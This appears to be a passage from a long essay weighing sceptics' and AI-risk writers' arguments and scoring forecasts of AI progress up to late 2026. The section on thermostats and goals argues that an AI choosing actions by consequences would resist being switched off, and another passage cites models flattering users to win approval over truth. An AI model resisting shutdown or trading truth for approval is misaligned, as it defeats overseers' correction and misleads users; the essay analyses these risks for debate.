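Gary Marcus found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's models of 2019 and 2020, gave wrong answers when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would avoid such mistakes. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he agreed with Marcus that huge training sets at best make up for the lack of a "world model", an internal picture of how things work. GPT-4 later answered the trophy question correctly. In November 2026, the programmer Vitalik Buterin summed up two years of progress in *Contra Scott on SURA* as going from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about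 prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No model could have copied that proof from its training text, because nobody had written one.

The octopus is a poor guide to current systems partly because companies no longer train them only on text. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for getting them right, for instance by writing code that passes its tests. The reward then depends on a fact outside the text, such as whether the code runs. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review on the benthams blog, accuses Bender and Hanna of ignoring this stage.

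Language models may also learn more from text alone than Bender and Koller expected. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Inside it they found a record of which side held each square, and when they altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. A board game is much simpler than the world, but the network had learned to represent the state of a board it was never shown.

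The reviewer on the benthams blog also argues that "autocomplete" would describe people, since brains too learn by association. This argument relies on a slogan about neurons and doesn't show that brains and language models learn alike. It does show that we can't infer much about what a system can do from a dismissive description of its parts. According to the review, Bender and Hanna respond that such comparisons devalue what it means to be human, which is a moral objection and doesn't address what AI could do.

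The parrot argument is weaker if a model solves problems unlike anything in its training text, and stronger if the model fails when someone rewords a question it had answered correctly. A critic can also insist that no performance, however good, would amount to understanding. No test could refute that position, but it gives no reason to think the system is harmless.

### A ladder with no rungs

Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and he rejected the picture of it as a ladder with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to pass them. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember for years where it left thousands of acorns, which no person can do.

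Pinker makes similar arguments. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He repeated that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous" and argued, among other things, that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

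Kelly and Pinker are right that intelligence can't always be ranked on a single ladder. If a machine scored higher than a person on all of a hundred abilities, it would be smarter by any standard. If it scored higher on sixty and lower on forty, the answer would depend on how much each ability counts, and there is no neutral way to decide that. But the warning about AI doesn't depend on an overall ranking. A machine that far surpassed people at finding security holes, designing viruses, making plans and persuading strangers would be dangerous even if it couldn't fold laundry.

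In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his *AI 2027* colleagues make fun of the objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. They borrow a joke from Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, who "proved" in 2017 that no machine could ever be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions too. It is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet is. Similarly, they argue, nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein, but both were smarter than a tree shrew. The joke has no bearing on whether anyone will build a machine smarter than humans.

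In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 by any ordinary use of the word, and that the trend will continue with GPT-9. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

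The pattern among AI models is weaker evidence of a single underlying ability than it looks. Each generation has had more computing power and data than the last, so its scores could rise together even if the abilities were largely unrelated, just as children's height and vocabulary both increase as they get older. This may not matter for Alexander's argument, because if companies keep adding computing power and nearly everything keeps improving, the machines get more capable whether or not *g* is real.

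Pinker and Kelly's position would be hard to defend if one system overtook experts in most fields, including fields its makers had not trained it for, but it would look right if progress stayed confined to a few heavily trained skills. Pinker had also said in 2022 that even if bigger models stopped blundering, this would not show that they were approaching AGI. He returned to the argument in November with Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which criticizes the ending of *AI 2027* in which machines exterminate humanity. Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire, observes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

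Some tasks may also limit how far AI can surpass people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many areas people already do about as well as possible, because the remaining errors come from chance. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the limit would be exactly at the human level. They compare this assumption to learning that the fastest runner reaches 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. They admit that forecasting may leave little room for improvement. Either prediction would be proved wrong if AI clearly and repeatedly beat the best teams at that task.

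In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, note that programs for the board game Go went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go shows that human ability is not a special threshold for AI. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games against itself in a few days, whereas nobody can simulate a drug trial or an election that way. Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on that difference.

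### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to change the world as those did, gradually and through many human decisions. They say we should measure AI's power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that high test scores don't show that a machine has much of it.

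They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. The examples below come from slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What appears | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | New methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
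| Adaptation | People change how they do things | Extreme personalisation |

There are limits to how fast each stage can go. At the invention stage, AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks that now dominate the field. A study of more than a billion citations found that it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or institutions, which societies won't let developers run as fast as they like.

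Innovation is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on a feedback loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data. But they needed more than two decades, because each new version had to be safe enough to try on a road.

To study adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, looked accurate in the company's own tests but later missed two thirds of cases. Adaptation can take the longest. Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they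 had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their work to suit the motors.

If this is right, a brilliant model in a laboratory has little power until people put it to use, and they will have years to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see many workable ways to control AI that fall between locking a machine away and having a person approve its every action. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Operators can monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly. Engineers can give each program only the access it needs for its job. To stop phishing, for instance, they would rely on email filters and browser warnings rather than try to build a model that refuses to write deceptive emails. They approve of training models to behave well but don't want safety to depend on it.

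### What the authors of "AI 2027" answered

Alexander and his colleagues object that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Two days before Alexander's group began writing, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it offline, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned. The group also cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement.

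The doctors' figure shows how quickly people take up a cheap general tool, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't delegated the treatment to it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The objection is much stronger for AI companies, which face little regulation, are good at using AI, and put new models to work at once. If AI speeds up AI research, caution in hospitals and factories does not slow the growth in capability. Alexander and his colleagues think the resulting systems could then help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's share of research to grow gradually, without a single moment of take-off. Alexander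 and his colleagues accept this but point out that exponential growth is also gradual, and that a slope without sudden jumps, like Mount Everest's, can still be dangerously steep.

The two sides also disagree about how much experience a machine needs. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so Alexander and his colleagues attribute the two decades spent on self-driving cars to a weakness of early software that later systems may not share. A teenager has had sixteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson, though a future AI might have comparable experience. Faster learning would not remove every delay, because a trial of a drug's five-year effects on people takes five years.

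The reply illustrates its argument about control with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password is probably enough unless your enemy is the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, in which case nothing will save you. Alexander and his colleagues think audits and filters would work against ordinary criminals but fail against a superintelligence, so its makers should ensure that it doesn't want to harm anyone. They agree that such controls are valuable early on and might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak. The two sides therefore disagree about control mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

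Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues disastrous goals of its own, a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the matter. Alexander and his colleagues answer that in early March 2020 many people also dismissed a coronavirus pandemic as speculative, because it depended on unconfirmed assumptions. The asteroid example itself supports a middle course, since astronomers kept measuring until they knew the answer and didn't treat 2 percent as zero in the meantime.

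### Common ground, and what happened to it in 2026

In July 2025 members of both camps met at a two-day workshop to look for things they strongly disagreed about in the near term, but couldn't find any. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

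The central concept in the statement is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that do almost everything faster and more cheaply. All six signatories agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think laboratories can't create it by making language models bigger, because it would need long experience in the real world. The other side thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years.

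They expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but thought it might still fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not run critical systems, and that outside auditors should examine the most advanced models. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

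The signatories expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematics of 2026 has already put that in doubt. Both camps shared this expectation, so the apparent mistake doesn't favour either of them, though it does weaken the idea that the next few years would look much the same whichever camp was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note to the joint statement that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Programmers have come close to having one. Cal Newport, himself a sceptic, writes that millions of them use AI agents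 every day with few problems. But disappointing products do not confirm the thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed users in 2025, because their argument was about how technology spreads, not about any one model.

The argument continued along similar lines in 2026. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers on AGI treat it as a universal solvent for human institutions. On the other side, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to being one of them. Buterin describes the two schools without fully joining either, and adds that even a technology only as important as the industrial revolution would be alarming. In the nineteenth century,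 people outside Europe suffered because they faced industrialised opponents without industry of their own.

### Thermostats and goals

The extinction scenario requires a machine that pursues goals, and Richard Seymour denies that a language model can do so. He writes in Jacobin that it has no more internal goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. He describes it as a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it, with no inner life and no active existence between uses. In his view, any goals it seems to have are human purposes built into its design.

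Seymour accepts that researchers may find it useful to talk as if a model had goals. He calls this the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Nick Bostrom and his followers argue that a machine with almost any goal would also want to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Seymour objects that a goal that only describes regular behaviour can't cause anything, so it can't generate further goals.

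A heat-seeking missile is a problem for this argument. It has no inner life either, but it turns when the aircraft turns, and the pilot is in just as much danger even if the missile's goal is only a description. The benthams reviewer makes the same objection to Bender and Hanna, who describe the feared machines as "sentient", arguing that an AI that steers the world towards some outcome can kill people without being conscious.

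A machine does not need real desires to acquire the subgoals that Bostrom describes. Chess programs usually protect their queens, even if no programmer made that a goal, because they compare the positions their moves lead to, and those in which they keep the queen tend to be better. Likewise, an AI that chose actions by their consequences would avoid being switched off if being switched off made its task less likely to succeed.

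The comparison with a thermostat works because a thermostat can do only one thing. If someone opens a window, it can turn up the heating but can't close the window. An AI agent can write programs, search for information, send messages and try another approach when one fails. Developers also run agents in a loop and let them keep notes, so the system as a whole persists even though the function at its centre is fixed.

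Seymour's argument is more persuasive as a doubt about whether AI systems pursue goals consistently. A system might chase a target in one conversation and drop it in the next, which would make it erratic without giving it a long-term plan. El Louadi (2025) offers some evidence of this kind in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He notes that language models flatter their users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, and says this looks like excessive deference rather than the cold pursuit of goals that the extinction scenarios require. But flattery can also be read as the pursuit of a goal. If a company trains a model on people's approval, and the model then seeks approval at the expense of the truth, it has learned to pursue something its makers didn't intend.

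The strongest evidence against Seymour would be an agent that, without being told to, gets around obstacles to finish a task in many different settings. Models that stopped when blocked, or strayed from the task as soon as the instructions changed, would support him.

### Newport's "fairy tale"

Newport's case against superintelligence is about engineering. He writes that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that if it is, it is still many technical innovations away. In his view, making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He thinks the companies cover this gap by saying that their models will work out the missing steps themselves through recursive self-improvement, an idea he dismisses as a crutch.

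He also points out that AI includes more than language models. Many impressive systems, including those that drive cars and predict the shapes of proteins, have little to do with language models. This supports his view that governments could restrain OpenAI and Anthropic without stopping progress in AI, but it doesn't establish any limits on what language models can do.

One of Newport's readers went further and argued in a comment that superintelligence is impossible. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the reader concluded that machines will always need human judgement. But the reader assumed that a superintelligence must never err and must be able to decide every question. Superintelligence in the usual sense only has to be far better than the best people, who can't decide every question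 either. The reader conceded that there might be machines that make some mistakes, but fewer than people do.

Newport's premise that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is true in the sense that nobody has a design for it. This is a weaker objection for language models than for a bridge, because engineers don't design most of what a model can do. They choose a training method, supply data and computing power, and find out afterwards what the model has learned. They had no design for translation or for writing code in many languages. The lack of a design is therefore poor evidence that an ability won't appear, though it isn't evidence that it will. Another reader pointed out that early in 2026 the best models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, and by September they had solved it. A third replied that such tests measure knowledge in neatly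 defined areas, not raw intelligence.

The most important question is whether AI can supply the missing innovations. El Louadi's November 2025 paper offers evidence for Newport's side that Newport's post leaves out. He writes that no system had ever kept improving itself without human help, that improvement in experiments levelled off after one or two rounds, and that people had devised every major design advance since 2023. He also argues that progress was getting more expensive. Between 2021 and 2025, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6, while research spending rose steeply.

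The findings about who made the advances are useful, but the exam scores aren't. Nobody can score more than 100 percent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top, whatever was happening to their abilities. El Louadi's graph of smooth progress has a similar fault. He calculated the models' prediction error from the growth in computing power instead of plotting measured results, using a known formula in which error falls steadily as computing power rises. A curve made this way will be smooth even if AI has begun to speed up research, because the formula doesn't account for better methods.

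El Louadi names an observation that would count against both his argument and Newport's: a model that proposes, tests and puts into use a new kind of AI design that people hadn't given it. A single case would show that AI can supply innovations, but an intelligence explosion would require this to happen repeatedly, with each generation needing less human help than the last. The companies would hold most of the evidence. The signatories of the joint statement disagree about whether to expect an explosion, but they all want that information to reach the public quickly.

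## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

If the two camps overestimate AI, their forecasts should keep proving too early. That is largely what happened in the first few decades of AI research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". The same year, I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of AI to be substantially solved within a generation. All four forecasts appear on the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026).

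Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns that AI could cause human extinction, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an August 2026 article that found AI had changed their work without replacing them. Hinton's main mistake was to assume that hospitals would not need radiologists once software could read scans well.

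There was a longer run of broken promises about self-driving cars. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but neither happened. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but Marcus complained in 2025 that they could already handle Menlo Park's streets a decade earlier and had still not driven through a winter in Buffalo. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) began *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his annual review of his own forecasts, with a former test pilot's advice that nothing is ever as good or as bad as it first seems.

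These failures make suspicion reasonable, but they don't show how often AI forecasts fail, because the Archive lists only forecasts its editors consider wrong or still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes, but it covers only the "loudest" public predictions. Its editors had settled five by September 2026, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four misses included a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in 2025. This came true late at his own company, which reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September.

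### Todd's review

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd has a stake in the result because in March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype.

Todd checked the figures in that article and the forecasts he had made since August 2025 as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks this panel of AI researchers, economists and others to predict AI's progress. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose past predictions of world events were unusually accurate, so Todd could compare his answers with each group's. He looked at how far each forecast was from the outcome and whether the outcome fell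 within his stated range, but did not calculate a formal score.

Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July.

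Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been a pretty good forecast. "Slightly" seems too mild, since a six-month promise that takes eighteen months has taken three times as long.

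The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, and an AI proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. The LEAP experts had been less pessimistic. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

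These five errors have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024 or return to the older one, so he often chose a number in between. The faster rate continued, and every forecast that assumed a slower one was too low. The errors are therefore weaker evidence than five independent ones would be, and a slowdown could make the next five forecasts all too high. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

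Todd's main finding is also mostly about people the critics don't accuse of overestimating AI. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna never said that superforecasters or the general public exaggerate AI. Testing the critics' claim requires forecasts by the people they do accuse, who believe the premise of AI-risk warnings.

### Forecasters who worry about AI

A survey by AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, comes close to such a test. At the start of 2025 it collected predictions for the end of the year from 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would cause something as bad as human extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which Epoch AI wrote with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project,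 reports the results.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
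| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These are the people whom critics call doomers, and they clearly overestimated only two of the seven figures, the results on a software test and how much the public would care. Their forecasts were nearly exact on two of the tests and much too low on revenue. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts doesn't show which group has the right date.

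The scenario *AI 2027* is a harder test because it commits to a detailed sequence of events. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did not expect everything to happen on schedule. In a note added to the scenario, they explain that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI, but that their median dates were later, meaning they thought AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

Ten months after the AI 2027 scenario was published, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario has superintelligence arriving about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would take about 49 months and arrive in the middle of 2029.

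Some individual predictions were more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on the software-repair test was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. Growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could handle almost exactly matched the forecasting model behind the scenario, but it was only 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph that Lifland and Kokotajlo had published with an error in it.

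By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of that rise may have occurred because they no longer counted the mid-2025 test predictions, including the software one, which had not come true. The update also lists failed predictions that have little to do with AI's capabilities. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company secures itself against criminal hackers and its own disgruntled staff. Neither seems to have happened. The largest error concerned how prominent AI would be in the public mind.

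*AI 2027* therefore overestimated the speed of progress, though by much less than readers who dismissed it as science fiction would have expected. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the failures and a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction, so critics can check the grades.

### A tournament and the Brier score

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022 before ChatGPT was released, asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The same participants were too optimistic about hydrogen fuel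 and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't doubtful about technology in general.

A Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so those forecasts score about 0.95 and 0.84.

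- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups scored far worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50 percent. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, which would both have looked excellent.

One event can't show who is the better forecaster, because things with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen. A handful of correct forecasts is also weak evidence of skill. If a thousand people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about thirty-one of them will get all five right, and some of them may come to be seen as good forecasters.

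Even a long forecasting record can mislead. Suppose two people spend twenty years stating the chance that AGI will arrive in the coming year. One always says 1 percent, the other always says 10 percent, and AGI arrives in the twentieth year. Their average Brier scores are 0.049 and 0.050, where lower is better, so the first person looks slightly more accurate despite having given AGI only a 1 percent chance in the year it arrived.

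Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts.

### Dated predictions by sceptics

Marcus deserves credit for making predictions with dates attached. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by around the end of 2025. The first high-confidence prediction for 2025 in Marcus's *Review of past predictions* is that AGI would not arrive that year. Another is that no single system would manage that year more than four of ten tasks he had chosen with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, to test where AI would be by the end of 2027. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen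 of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive by the date Musk had forecast. Marcus (2026) notes in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk now says AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each forecast, and Musk didn't respond to either offer. But "no AGI this year" is a no-change forecast, and such forecasts are nearly always right over twelve months. They offer little help in judging whether AGI will come in three years or in fifteen, which is the question that divides Marcus from the safety advocates he criticizes.

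Marcus did worse at predicting investment. He had doubted that OpenAI would get another big round of funding, and in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he admits he was "flat out wrong about investors". His worst miss was on mathematics. Besides ridiculing Schmidt, he wrote in a summer 2025 essay that he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists except at menial work. About a year later, they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. His broader claim in the same essay, that AGI within two or three years doesn't "pass the sniff test", can't be judged before the middle of 2027 at the earliest.

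Ed Zitron, a writer who regards the AI industry as a financial bubble, has made predictions about companies, which the programmer Dan Luu checks against published accounts in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. Zitron also said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Revenue at Google's parent company then rose by 15 percent in 2025 and by 23 percent in the first half of 2026. Luu does not habitually side with enthusiasts, and in 2022 found that futurists including Ray Kurzweil were generally wrong too.

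Sceptics had a stronger case about AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that agents might join the workforce in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes one that spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and expected agents to take a decade. Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. Within months, however, programmers were using coding agents heavily, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the tools had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". The failure of Altman's forecast for 2025 was therefore a poor guide to 2026, at least for programming.

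### How the dates moved in 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. In August 2025 the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the year's progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but much slower than the very fast progress he had considered a serious possibility. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that most of the forecasters it tracked who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, while all those who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. People who revise in both directions are at least responding to evidence, although such frequent changes suggest that each date is rather unreliable.

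The LEAP panel expected AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2100 and expected it around 2050 if it came at all. Superforecasters said 2047. Experts also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. While they were still answering the survey, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

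In August the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates between late 2027 and early 2030 for AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

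All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every mental task before 2028. The revision rests heavily on METR's estimate for a single company, which METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Several of their simpler calculations extend short recent trends in a straight line or an exponential curve.

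Others also moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November under the headline *"I was seriously wrong"*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was known for arguing that AI becomes impressive much faster than it becomes useful. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

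Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and 2040 as his median date for full automation. He had previously argued for a wait of several decades. High test scores trouble him less than others because, as Epoch AI notes, he has long regarded benchmarks as a poor measure of progress towards AGI. On that view, forecasters could underestimate AI's scores on every test in this record and still be right that AGI is far off.

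### Extinction forecasts remain unscored

The early arrival of AI capabilities is evidence about the accuracy of capability forecasts, but not about whether powerful AI would be hostile. It raises p(doom), the estimated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, only by making powerful AI seem closer.

We also can't use accuracy on recent questions to decide whom to trust about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the 2022 tournament. In it, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, according to Longterm Wiki. When the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their long-run estimates, the correlations were all close to zero, so people who had been right about the near future were not noticeably more or less worried than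 the others.

The outcome in 2100 will provide little evidence of whether the experts or the superforecasters were more accurate. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and the experts' Brier score will then be 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.00001, a difference far too small to prove that either group forecast better.

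## What tests and trials show AI can do now

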